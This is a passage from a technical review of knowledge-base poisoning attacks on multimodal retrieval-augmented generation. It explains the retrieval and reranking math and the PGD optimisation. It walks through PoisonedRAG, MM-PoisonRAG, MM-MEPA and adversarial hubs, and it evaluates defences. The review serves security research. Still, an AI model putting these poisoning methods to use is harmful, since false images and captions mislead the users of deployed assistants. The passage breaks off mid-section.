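# Adversarial robustness of multimodal retrieval-augmented generation, and the shortage of datasets for testing it

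## How multimodal retrieval systems answer questions, and where an attacker can interfere

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches an outside collection, called the knowledge base, and a language model then answers a question using what the search returned. Developers adopted RAG because a language model on its own has only the facts it learned in training, some of them out of date, and sometimes invents others. In multimodal RAG, the retrieved material, the question, or both can include images. A retriever scores the entries in the knowledge base, often images with captions, against the question. A generator, here a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input), then writes the answer from the question and the best-scoring entries.

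Anyone who can write to the knowledge base therefore has some influence over the answers. A poisoned entry is one that an attacker has added or altered to change answers. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps answering correctly while someone deliberately tries to make it fail.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a town museum runs an assistant over its photograph archive, and a visitor types: "What colour is the roof of the old boathouse?" Before any visitor arrives, a neural network called an image encoder has turned each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers placed so that related items lie close together. A text encoder now does the same for the question. The retriever compares the question's embedding with every stored one, commonly by cosine similarity, which treats two embeddings $u$ and $v$ as arrows and measures the angle between them:

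$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The retriever keeps the $k$ highest-scoring entries, the top-k. In the notation of Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG, with $E$ for the encoder, $\sigma$ for the similarity score and $D_1,\dots,D_N$ for the entries, this is

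$$R(q,\mathcal{D})=\operatorname{Top}_k\left(\{\sigma(E(q),E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how an attack on this step works. In this example, the question's embedding is (3, 4) and the archive holds two genuine photographs. The attacker adds a third image, which shows the same boathouse with its green roof recoloured red.

| Entry | Embedding | Dot product with (3, 4) | Cosine |
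|---|---|---|---|
| Boathouse, green roof (right) | (4, 3) | 24 | 24/25 = 0.960 |
| Town bridge | (5, 0) | 15 | 15/25 = 0.600 |
| Boathouse, red roof (poisoned) | (5, 12) | 63 | 63/65 = 0.969 |

With $k=1$, the generator now receives the red roof instead of the green one. With $k=2$, it receives both, and the outcome depends on which picture it relies on. Some systems rank by dot product instead of cosine. Dot product also favors longer vectors, so the poisoned entry would win by 63 to 24, a much wider margin than under cosine.

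Many systems rerank the search results before generating an answer. *Ask in Any Modality* (Abootorabi, Zobeiri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multimodal RAG, describes reranking as an optional stage in which another model reorders the candidates. A typical reranker is a cross-encoder, which reads the question and one entry together. This is somewhat more accurate than comparing two embeddings made separately, but much slower because the model must run again for every entry, so it is usually applied only to a short list. A poisoned entry must then also survive reranking to reach the generator, so Tran and colleagues count reranking among the stages where a defence can be placed.

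### Four designs

The museum assistant matches a text question directly against images, using separate encoders that map text and images into a shared embedding space. This design suits questions whose answers are visible in an image. *WebQA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking which of two festivals has a castle in the background. Because the evidence is in the image itself, an attacker can change it by altering what the image shows.

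Other systems accept a photograph along with the question. For example, a traveller might photograph a church and ask when it was built, which the photograph cannot show. *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested a pipeline that links the photograph to one of 100,000 Wikipedia articles, each stored with its lead image, and then has a language model answer from that article. Better recognition of the photographed object could raise accuracy from 18% to 45.6%, so accuracy depends heavily on which entry the photograph matches. An attacker can therefore also interfere by altering the photograph, without touching the knowledge base.

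In a third approach, a captioning model writes a description of every image in advance, and the retriever compares the question with these descriptions instead of the images. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), whose attack has its own section below, gives formulas for both caption-based and shared-space scores. For a question $q$, an image $I_i$ and its automatic caption $c_i$, the caption-based score is $\mathrm{sim}(E_t(q),E_t(c_i))$ and the shared-space score is $\mathrm{sim}(E_t(q),E_v(I_i))$, where $E_t$ encodes text and $E_v$ encodes images. In the paper's caption-based system, the generator receives the image but not the caption. If the captioning model writes "a wooden boathouse beside a lake" for both the boathouse with the green roof and the one with the red roof, the retriever gives the two entries identical scores, and the difference can be detected only when the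 generator processes the images.

The last design searches images of document pages. Older systems for PDF files extract the words, detect the layout, cut the text into chunks and perhaps caption the figures, and each step can lose something. *ColPali* (2024) introduced a retriever that embeds a picture of the whole page. It represents a page by many short vectors of 128 numbers, and does the same for the words of the question. The score, often called MaxSim, is

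$$\mathrm{LI}(q,d)=\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\langle E_q^{(i)},E_d^{(j)}\rangle$$

For each question vector $E_q^{(i)}$, the retriever finds the most similar page vector $E_d^{(j)}$, then adds up these best-match similarities to score the page. Regions that match poorly do not lower the score. In principle, then, a page can rank high because a few regions match the question very well, so an attacker could leave the rest of the page looking ordinary.

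### CLIP and the gap between images and text

Searching images with text requires two encoders whose outputs are comparable. The model that made this common is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. The method is contrastive: in each batch of $N$ pairs, training pushes up the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and pushes down that of the $N^2-N$ false pairings. At their batch size of 32,768 that is over a billion false pairings at a time. For unit-length image embeddings $x_i$ and text embeddings $y_i$, the image-to-text half of the loss is

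$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to T}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

and the text-to-image half swaps the roles. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates near misses. It ended at 1/100 in CLIP, so a true pair that beats a false one by just 0.05 in cosine gets $e^5$, or about 148 times, the weight.

*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two separate regions, so a picture of a boathouse and the word "boathouse" do not end up side by side. The paper named this separation the modality gap and measured a distance of 0.82 between the centres of the two regions. It proposed that each encoder confines its outputs to a narrow cone even before training, that two encoders with different random starting weights get different cones, and that contrastive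 training then keeps the cones apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) disputes part of this explanation. It attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, because a gap still appeared in a simulation that removed the other suspected causes. The cause is still an open question, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews several competing accounts, including an experiment in low dimensions where no gap appeared. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) also measures the gap as the distance between centres.

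For retrieval, the size of the gap matters more than its origin, and the 2022 figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. The average cosine was 0.47 between two CLIP image embeddings and 0.51 between two text embeddings. For unit vectors, those averages are close to the squared lengths of the two centres, so the average cosine $c$ between an image and a text satisfies $0.82^2\approx0.47+0.51-2c$, which gives $c\approx0.15$. A text question therefore scores about 0.5 against a random text and about 0.15 against a random image. In a knowledge base that mixes the two, text entries have an advantage unrelated to relevance unless the system corrects for it. The gap probably also helps an attacker, because if even the right photograph scores well below 1, an image computed to be closer to the question can outscore it.

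### Computing an adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to pixels, computed to change a model's output while the image looks much the same to people. The standard way to compute one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a test of image classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. One step is

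$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^{t}}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The attack moves each value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$ back within that limit.

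The limit $\epsilon$ is the pixel budget. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. If a value starts at 100 and each step changes it by 2, four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. With this budget and step size, 20 steps cut a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, from 87.3% to 45.8%, even though Mądry and colleagues had specially trained the classifier to resist such attacks.

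An attacker targeting a retrieval system optimizes a different quantity. To get an image retrieved, each step increases the similarity between the image and the question. To get a particular wrong answer, each step reduces the generator's loss on that answer. An attacker can also combine the two goals in a weighted sum, as *One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025) does for document pages. But a pixel budget covers only one kind of tampering. Repainting the boathouse roof is a semantic edit, a visible and plausible change to what the picture shows. It exceeds a budget of 8/255, yet a viewer who has never seen the boathouse would notice nothing odd.

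### Who can plant an entry, and what they know

An attacker could be an insider, such as an employee who can upload to a company's document store, but public collections are open to many more people. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) points to Wikipedia editors and to anyone who can publish fake news or run a malicious website that a system's operator later collects. It cites an earlier study, which conservatively estimated that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. A seller on an online marketplace could also plant malicious content if the shop's assistant searches product listings, since sellers supply both the pictures and the descriptions.

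An attacker who can plant an entry does not necessarily know how the system works. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the internals of the attacked models, which PGD needs to compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access. White-box access can be realistic, since many systems use retrievers that anyone can download. Papers define the term differently, however. Zou and colleagues call an attack white-box when the attacker has the retriever's parameters, and they never grant access to the generator, while Shereen and colleagues use the term for access to both. An attacker without access can compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one, which is called transfer. The attacker can also write a false caption or edit the picture without using gradients.

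### Two conditions for a targeted attack

PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2025, dealt only with text, but most of the multimodal work builds on its analysis. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, for instance "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", and plants texts meant to make the system give that answer. Each text has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition requires the text to be among the top-k results for the question. The generation condition requires it to lead the generator to the target answer. Zou and colleagues test the generation condition with the text as the only context, reasoning that a text that produces the target answer alone is more likely to do so alongside other texts.

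The conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question is the easiest text to retrieve but contains no answer. The attack therefore builds each text from two pieces. A language model writes a short passage asserting the wrong answer, and the attacker tests it and requests another if it fails, which took about two attempts on average. The attacker then puts a second piece in front of this passage to get the text retrieved. An attacker with white-box access to the retriever optimises this piece against it, while one without access pastes in the question.

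The crude version was enough. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, five planted texts per question among 2,681,468 clean ones produced the target answer for 97% of 100 questions, with or without access to the retriever. The comparison attacks show why both conditions matter:

| Planted text (Natural Questions) | Retrieval score (F1) | Target answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.00 | 3% |
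| Text optimised only to sway the generator | 0.00 | 2% |
| False passage without the question | 0.48 | 69% |
| Question plus false passage | 0.96 | 97% |

The false passage alone did rather well, and it reached 100% on HotpotQA, a second question set, because a passage about a topic tends to match questions about it anyway. The 97% should be read with care because the system retrieved five texts and the attacker planted five. A retrieval score of 0.96 therefore means that, on average, 4.8 of the 5 texts given to the generator were the attacker's, leaving almost no true information to contradict them.

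Images make the retrieval condition harder to meet by simple means, because an attacker cannot paste a question into a photograph without it being visible. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) applies both conditions to pairs of images and text, and Shereen and colleagues apply them to document pages. *MM-PoisonRAG* (2025) includes a global attack meant only to spoil answers across all questions, rather than to produce a particular answer.

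### Measuring the damage

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. In a targeted attack on $M$ questions, each question usually counts as one attempt, which succeeds if the generator gives the attacker's chosen answer. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the target answer appeared as a string in the output. This method gave a rate of 97% for GPT-4, compared with 92% when they judged the outputs by hand.

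In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues split the attack success rate into two figures: the share of questions for which the retriever returns the poisoned image, and the share for which the generator, when given that image, produces the target answer. The end-to-end rate counts only questions where both happen, so it cannot exceed the lower of the two.

Retrieval recall measures the search step alone. Its simplest form, which Shereen and colleagues use, is the share of questions for which the retriever returns a relevant entry. Recall@K counts only the top K results. An attack can succeed without lowering recall, because a retriever that returns five entries may include both the relevant one and a poisoned one. PoisonedRAG uses "recall" differently, for the share of planted texts that the retriever returns, so a high value favors the attacker.

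Answer accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly, and comparing it before and after an attack shows the harm to users. The drop in accuracy can differ from the attack success rate. In the Natural Questions experiment, the system answered 70% of the target questions correctly before the attack. A 97% success rate therefore corresponds to a loss of at most 70 points of accuracy, and at least 27 of the 97 successes replaced one wrong answer with another. An attack that fails to produce its target answer may still cause the generator to replace a correct answer with some other wrong one, which lowers accuracy without adding to the success rate.

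### The question sets that attackers reuse

Most attack studies start from question sets that other researchers built to test ordinary performance. Four recur.

- **MultimodalQA:** Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2021), in *MultiModalQA*, assembled 29,918 questions over Wikipedia text, tables and images, and 35.7% of them require combining these sources.
- **WebQA:** Chang and colleagues collected about 25,000 text questions answerable from images with descriptions and 24,000 answerable from text snippets, with some 900,000 sources to search in the full version.
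- **InfoSeek:** Chen and colleagues' photograph-plus-question set has 1.35 million automatically generated examples and 8,900 written by people.
- **ViDoRe:** *ColPali* came with this set of ten page-retrieval tasks; Macé, Loison and Faysse (2025), in *ViDoRe Benchmark V2*, added four harder datasets once top models had passed 90% on the original's main ranking score, and *ViDoRe V3* (2026) has 26,000 pages and 3,099 questions.

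These sets supply questions, correct answers and the entries that support them. MultimodalQA and WebQA also supply distractors, which are entries that resemble the right one but do not answer the question. Distractors test how well a retriever searches and are not designed to deceive a generator. The sets contain no poisoned entries or target answers, so each team that studies an attack selects its own questions, invents its own wrong answers and makes its own false images or captions. Two attacks with reported success rates on WebQA may therefore share little besides the source of their questions.

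## Poisoned images and captions: MM-PoisonRAG and MM-MEPA

*MM-PoisonRAG*, which first appeared in February 2025 and was published in final form at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, attacks multimodal RAG mainly by pairing false images with false captions. *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, March 2026) reuses much of its test procedure for an attack called MM-MEPA, which changes only the text attached to images. Together, the two studies give some idea of how much damage comes from the image and how much from the text. The split seems to depend largely on whether the generator receives the caption.

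### The system under attack

*MM-PoisonRAG* follows a pipeline from *MLLM Is a Strong Reranker* (2024). CLIP scores the question against the images alone and passes the top twenty to a reranker. The reranker is a vision-language model that takes the question with one image and its caption at a time and judges whether that entry is relevant. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes the entry's new score. The generator then receives the top image for a MultimodalQA question, or the top two for a WebQA question, without the captions.

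Captions make a large difference to the reranker. On WebQA, a LLaVA reranker trained without captions placed 54.5% of the right images in its top two, compared with 79.7% for one trained with captions. Most captions in these question sets are little more than names of objects or places, but a name often connects a photograph to a question. An attacker who controls captions therefore has some influence over which entries the reranker keeps, even though the initial search ignores text.

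The attack experiments used 125 questions from MultimodalQA and 1,261 from WebQA, with CLIP-type retrievers and with LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat as generators. Both generators date from 2023 and are now several generations old. The experiments do not show whether newer models would be better at noticing a suspicious entry, or easier to mislead because they follow retrieved evidence more faithfully.

### One question or all of them

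The local attack aims at one question and one chosen wrong answer. For the boathouse with the green roof, a language model might propose "red" and write a caption that mentions the red roof, and an image generator would then draw a red-roofed boathouse to match. The global attack has no particular answer in mind. It plants a single entry that should come up for every question and spoil whatever the generator writes. The study gives each attack two levels of access:

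| Attack | What the attacker can inspect | How the attacker makes the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Local, black-box | Nothing | False caption and a generated picture to match |
| Local, retriever access | Retriever | The same pair, with the pixels then adjusted towards the question |
| Global, retriever access | Retriever | One image adjusted towards all the questions together |
| Global, full access | Retriever, reranker and generator | One image optimised against all three models |

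With retriever access, the local attacker starts from the generated picture and runs projected gradient descent. Writing $E_v$ and $E_t$ for the image and text encoders, $I'$ for the poisoned image and $q$ for the question, the quantity to increase is

$$\cos\left(E_v(I'),E_t(q)\right)$$

The global attacker replaces this single similarity with a sum over many questions:

$$L_{\mathrm{ret}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\left(E_v(I'),E_t(q_i)\right)$$

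A high score at this stage does not carry the entry past the reranker. The global attacker therefore attaches a text that presents the entry as relevant whatever the question is. With full access, the attacker can also optimise the image against the two later stages. If $T'$ is the attached text and $a'$ a fixed, useless reply, the joint objective has the form

$$L=\lambda_1L_{\mathrm{ret}}+\lambda_2\sum_{i}\log p_{\mathrm{rerank}}(\text{relevant}\mid q_i,I',T')+\lambda_3\sum_{i}\log p_{\mathrm{gen}}(a'\mid q_i,I',T')$$

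The weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ set how much each stage counts. Because of the logarithms, the sum increases most when the attack improves where it is weakest. Raising the reranker's probability of "relevant" from 0.01 to 0.90 adds about 4.5 to the sum for that question, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds less than 0.1. The first two terms correspond to the retrieval condition and the last to the generation condition.

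### Why one image can match every question

A single picture can be the best match for questions about boathouses, festivals and earrings because it can lie close to all of them in a retriever's embedding space. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) worked out this geometry for several retrievers in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, and they call an item that lies close to a great many queries a hub.

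Take a unit-length image embedding $v$ and unit-length question embeddings $q_1,\dots,q_n$, and let $c$ be the average of the question embeddings. The average cosine between the image and the questions is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v\cdot q_i=v\cdot c=\lVert c\rVert\cos(v,c)$$

The average score depends on the questions only through the centre of their cluster, $c$, so an attacker can raise it by turning the image's embedding towards that one point. This can help because text embeddings share a direction. If the questions pointed in all directions, $c$ would be close to zero and turning towards it would achieve nothing. For the encoder ImageBind, Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.219 between unrelated texts, and of 0.454 between the texts and their centre.

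The modality gap separates genuine images from text, so even the correct images score rather low. The average cosine between a photograph and its own caption was 0.311. An image moved towards the centre of the captions had an average cosine of 0.392 with all the captions, compared with 0.014 for an ordinary image. The moved image was therefore closer to a typical caption than that caption's own photograph was. By the formula, it was about 30 degrees from the centre (0.392/0.454 is 0.863, the cosine of 30 degrees).

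The full experiment used 5,000 photographs, with 25,000 captions as queries. The attacker saw 100 of the captions and could change each colour value in an image by at most 16 levels out of 255. With ImageBind, one altered image came first for 21,136 captions and reached the top ten for 99.0% of them all. The natural photograph that came first most often did so for 102. The queries were descriptions of pictures rather than questions, but the argument applies to any queries that cluster around a centre.

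In the same experiment, adding the hub cut the share of queries with the right photograph in first place from 48.4% to 10.9%. The share with the right photograph in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because the hub takes up just one place. A system that reads a single entry therefore loses most of its correct results, while one that reads ten usually still has the evidence it needs, and the outcome then depends on how the generator treats the hub. The hub is also less effective against image queries. When Zhang and colleagues searched bird photographs with other bird photographs, it came first in just 5.5% of searches, because queries and entries were now on the same side of the gap and genuine matches scored much higher.

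### What the local attack achieved

The local attack in *MM-PoisonRAG* produced the attacker's answer for up to 46.4% of MultimodalQA questions (58 of 125) when the attacker had no access to any part of the system. With access to the retriever, the best result was 56.8% (71 questions). Optimising the pixels therefore added 13 questions, and most of the attack's success came from pairing a plausible false picture with a plausible caption. Each question is worth 0.8 percentage points, and a later section gives the margin of error for these results.

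The attack was far weaker on WebQA. There the generator reads two entries, so a true picture can appear alongside the false one. The questions probably matter too. *MLLM Is a Strong Reranker* reports that 44% of WebQA's image questions need more than one source, and the attacker has made only one entry. If a question asks which of two carvings is better preserved, a false picture of one carving may not decide the answer. MultimodalQA's image questions each depend on a single picture, which makes them very favourable to this attack.

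### What the global attack achieved

The abstract of *MM-PoisonRAG* reports that one poisoned entry reduced accuracy to 0%. This happened in only one configuration, where the attacker had full access and Qwen-VL-Chat answered WebQA questions. Every other configuration left some answers correct. The attack's effect depended on which models served as the reranker and the generator. When these were different models, the full-access attack nearly failed, leaving accuracy on MultimodalQA at 46–47%.

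One likely reason is that when one model does both the reranking and the generation, the pixel changes that make it accept the entry as relevant also influence how it writes the answer. With two models, the same image has to manipulate both. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that using separate models for reranking and generation is a simple precaution. It would not stop the local attack, which does not need access to either model's internals.

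Full access is also a strong assumption. It is realistic for a system built entirely from downloadable models, if the attacker knows which ones, but not for an assistant whose generator is behind a company's interface. For most deployed systems, the black-box local figure of 46.4% is probably the more relevant of the headline numbers.

### Transfer between retrievers

The poisoned entries from the local attack also worked on retrievers they were not optimised for. *MM-PoisonRAG* reports effective transfer across four retrievers, with OpenCLIP and SigLIP among the targets. This is less surprising than it would be for an ordinary adversarial perturbation, because the content of the picture also matches the question. Any competent retriever should rank a picture of a red-roofed boathouse high for a question about a boathouse, even if the pixel adjustments are less effective on a new model.

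A hub has no such content to fall back on, and its transfer is erratic. Zhang and colleagues computed hubs on substitute models and tried them on four targets:

| Target retriever | Right photograph first, no attack | Transferred hub first |
|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 76.9% |
| OpenCLIP, transformer version | 48.5% | 76.2% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 0.2% |
| OpenCLIP, ResNet version | 28.3% | 0.1% |

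The two vulnerable targets have almost identical scores on the clean collection, which suggests that their encoders are very similar. Transfer between such similar encoders is not strong evidence about transfer in general. An attacker with no substitute model can query the real one and keep the random changes that help, but with up to 100,000 queries, the hub ranked first for at most 5.0% of captions. The attacker's knowledge of the retriever therefore matters much more for an attack on all questions than for an attack on one.

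### Defences tested against MM-PoisonRAG

The study tried paraphrasing, in which a language model rewords the user's question before the search in the hope that an entry tuned to the original wording won't match the new one. It also tried consistency filters, which look for entries whose image and caption do not belong together. Neither defense stopped the attacks, and the filters detected 0% of the poisoned entries.

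In the local attack, the attacker makes the picture to match a false caption, so a filter that looks for mismatched pairs doesn't detect it. Paraphrasing the question is a defence against gibberish, but the poisoned entries are not gibberish. "What colour is the boathouse roof?" and "Which colour did they paint the roof of the boathouse?" have nearly the same embedding, and the false entry is relevant to both.

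Zhang and colleagues tested a different countermeasure against hubs, query-bank normalisation, which compares entries in advance with a stock of typical queries and lowers the scores of those that match suspiciously well with many of them. It reduced the share of captions for which the universal hub ranked first from 85.1%, averaged over 100 such hubs, to 0.0%, and slightly improved ordinary retrieval. However, it takes considerable work, because the system has to repeat the comparison whenever somebody adds an entry. A less demanding version still let the hub into the top ten for 45.2% of captions.

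An attacker can also target a group of related queries, rather than a single query or all of them. Zhang and colleagues sorted the captions into 1,000 groups by meaning and built hubs for individual groups. These hubs ranked first for every caption in their group, and normalisation reduced that only to 95.3%, because the stock of typical queries contained few from any one group. For someone who wants to mislead people about a single product or place, such a hub would be more useful than a universal one and harder to notice. The experiment tested retrieval, but not what a generator would do with the image.

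### MM-MEPA: changing only the words

Many collections protect their images better than their text. A news archive may restrict access to its original photographs while staff or volunteers write the captions, and a shop may check product photographs but accept the seller's description. Edemacu and Shokri consider such collections. Their attacker cannot alter an image but can change its metadata (its caption, tags or description) or add an entry that pairs the original image with new text.

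Their systems differ from the pipeline described above in two ways. The retriever scores image and caption together, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the generator receives both. For unit-length embeddings $e_q$ of the question, $e_I$ of the image and $e_t$ of the caption,

$$\mathrm{score}=\alpha\,(e_q\cdot e_I)+(1-\alpha)\,(e_q\cdot e_t)$$

Suppose the genuine boathouse photograph scores 0.25 against the question and its caption scores 0.60. With $\alpha=0.5$, the entry scores 0.425. An attacker adds the same photograph with a caption that scores 0.75, and the new entry scores 0.50. Both entries have the same image score, so the attacker's entry ranks higher at every value of $\alpha$ below 1. Giving images more weight within that range would narrow the gap without changing the order.

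The attacker wants a caption that lies close to the question but not so far from the picture that a consistency check would reject it. Edemacu and Shokri write this as a constrained problem:

$$\max_t\; e_q\cdot e_t\quad\text{subject to}\quad e_I\cdot e_t\ge\tau$$

Gradients are of little help here because a caption has to be readable text, not just any point in the embedding space, so the attacker searches among candidates instead. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes several captions that each assert a plausible wrong answer. The attacker discards those whose similarity to the image falls below the threshold $\tau$ and keeps the remaining caption that best matches the question. The study calls the setting black-box, but both comparisons require an encoder. An attacker who does not know the system's encoder would need a substitute, which is easy to get because CLIP is free to download.

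### What MM-MEPA achieved

Edemacu and Shokri used subsets of 230 MultimodalQA questions and 2,511 WebQA questions, compared with 125 and 1,261 in the final version of *MM-PoisonRAG*. They combined four retrievers with two generators, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, and planted one false caption per question. As before, the generator read one entry per MultimodalQA question and two per WebQA question.

| Question set and retriever | Right entry found, no attack | Poisoned entry retrieved | Success with BLIP-2 | Success with LLaVA |
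|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, CLIP | 96.5% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| MultimodalQA, FLAVA | 69.1% | 38.3% | 48.0% | 36.6% |
| MultimodalQA, OpenCLIP | 97.8% | 43.5% | 53.0% | 40.1% |
| MultimodalQA, SigLIP | 15.2% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 73.3% |
| WebQA, CLIP | 66.1% | 89.1% | 64.5% | 52.4% |
| WebQA, FLAVA | 68.4% | 89.1% | 63.9% | 51.6% |
| WebQA, OpenCLIP | 78.5% | 94.1% | 66.7% | 54.7% |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 15.7% | 11.4% | 25.4% | 24.2% |

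The highest reported attack success rate, 91%, comes from SigLIP with BLIP-2 on MultimodalQA. That retriever found the right entry for only 15.2% of questions before the attack, so the result is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a system someone might deploy. With the other three retrievers, success rates on MultimodalQA ranged from 36.6% to 53.0%.

Even these figures are probably too high. The study counts a success whenever the generator's answer appears anywhere in the poisoned caption, whether or not the retriever returned that caption. On WebQA with SigLIP and BLIP-2, the success rate is more than double the rate at which the poisoned entry reached the generator. The gap on MultimodalQA is smaller. The published rates there fit fractions of 202 questions but not of 230 (no whole number out of 230 gives 40.1%), so the count seems to leave out 28 questions. If so, CLIP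 with BLIP-2 had 101 successes, but the retriever returned the poisoned caption for only 93 questions, so the attack did not cause at least eight of those successes. A short answer can match a word in the caption by chance, and a generator may give the wrong answer even without an attack.

Accuracy is the safer measure. With CLIP and LLaVA, it fell from 59.6% to 41.3% on MultimodalQA and from 38.3% to 7.9% on WebQA. The attack did more damage on WebQA, the reverse of the result in *MM-PoisonRAG*.

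On WebQA, a second entry gave little protection. With OpenCLIP and BLIP-2, accuracy dropped by 30.0 points, from 34.5% to 4.5%. The share of questions for which the retriever returned at least one right entry dropped by only 13.7 points, from 78.5% to 64.8%. Questions that lost their last right entry can therefore account for at most 13.7 of the 30.0 points. Some others may have needed two right entries and kept only one. In the remaining cases, the false caption probably overrode either genuine evidence beside it or a correct answer that BLIP-2 would have given without such evidence. The figures do not separate these two possibilities. BLIP-2 often answered correctly without a right entry. With SigLIP and no attack, it answered 32.4% of WebQA questions correctly, although the retriever found a right entry for only 15.7%.

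### Paraphrasing and consistency checks against MM-MEPA

Paraphrasing the questions did little to weaken the attack, though it seems a natural defence because the attacker writes each caption for one particular question. Edemacu and Shokri had GPT-4.1 mini reword every question and reran the tests with the same captions. The largest fall in success across all sixteen combinations was 4.5 points, from 91.6% to 87.1%. With CLIP on MultimodalQA, the retriever returned the poisoned caption slightly more often after paraphrasing, rising from 40.4% to 40.9% of the time.

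Rewording the questions is a fairly mild test, because any retriever useful to ordinary users should return the same entries for questions with the same meaning. The model that reworded the questions also wrote the captions, and may have favoured similar phrasing. Within these limits, the test still shows that the captions do not depend on exact wording, so rewording a question cannot be expected to prevent their retrieval.

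Edemacu and Shokri also compared each image's similarity to its true caption with its similarity to the false one. The two distributions were nearly the same for all four retrievers. The attacker had selected the false captions by this same measure, so a filter based on it is unlikely to catch them. CLIP-style similarity is also insensitive to small errors. In one of the study's examples, a false caption describes the singer P. Susheela as wearing stud earrings. Nearly everything in such a caption fits the photograph, so one wrong detail barely changes the embedding. Edemacu and Shokri suggest checking captions against particular regions of an image instead, which would at least focus the check on details such as the earrings.

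### What the image and the text each contribute

*MM-PoisonRAG* includes a test similar to MM-MEPA, in which the attacker attaches a false caption to the true image. The system retrieved this entry 43.2% of the time, but the generator gave the attacker's answer only 4.8% of the time. In MM-MEPA's test with CLIP and LLaVA on MultimodalQA, the poisoned caption was retrieved at almost the same rate, 40.4%, but the reported success rate was 40.1%. The later study's criterion for success is easier to meet, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap, especially since accuracy also fell by 18 points.

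A better explanation is that the caption never reaches the generator. In the pipeline of *MLLM Is a Strong Reranker*, CLIP gives two entries with the same image the same score, and only the reranker uses the caption. A rate of 43.2% is roughly what we would expect if the reranker had little basis for choosing between a true and a false caption on the same photograph. The generator then receives only the photograph, which shows a green roof, and answers "green". If the system in *MM-PoisonRAG* handles captions in the same way, the false caption can help its entry get retrieved but cannot affect the answer. MM-MEPA's generators do receive the caption, and their answers often follow it.

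Attacks on the first kind of system need a false image to work well. A false caption alone succeeded 4.8% of the time, while adding a matching false image raised this to as much as 46.4%. In the second kind of system, false text is enough, and the attacker needs no image generator and no gradients. Withholding captions from the generator would prevent this attack, but it would also remove facts that captions often contain and a photograph cannot show. By contrast, *FAIRP* (2026), covered in a later section, assumes an attacker who can alter images but not the text paired with them.

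The caption in an MM-MEPA entry contradicts the image, so a person or a model could catch the error without outside information by comparing the caption's claim with the roof in the photograph. In the false pair from the local attack, however, the caption and image match, so exposing it requires comparing the pair with other entries or with something already known about the boathouse.

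## Attacks on systems that users query with a photograph: Poisoned-MRAG, PoisonedEye and HV-Attack

When a user sends a photograph with a question, a poisoned entry has to resemble the photograph as well as match the question's wording. This makes the attacker's task harder, because users' photographs vary more than their phrasing of common questions. However, the attacker can also target the photograph itself.

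### Matching a photograph as well as a question

Many of these systems add the image embedding to the text embedding. For a photograph $I_q$ with question $u_q$, and an entry with image $I_j$ and text $t_j$, *FAIRP* gives the two sums as

$$\mathbf{q}=f_I(I_q)+f_T(u_q),\qquad \mathbf{d}_j=f_I(I_j)+f_T(t_j)$$

where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the image and text encoders. Multiplying the sums out gives four similarities:

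$$\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j=f_I(I_q)\cdot f_I(I_j)+f_T(u_q)\cdot f_T(t_j)+f_I(I_q)\cdot f_T(t_j)+f_T(u_q)\cdot f_I(I_j)$$

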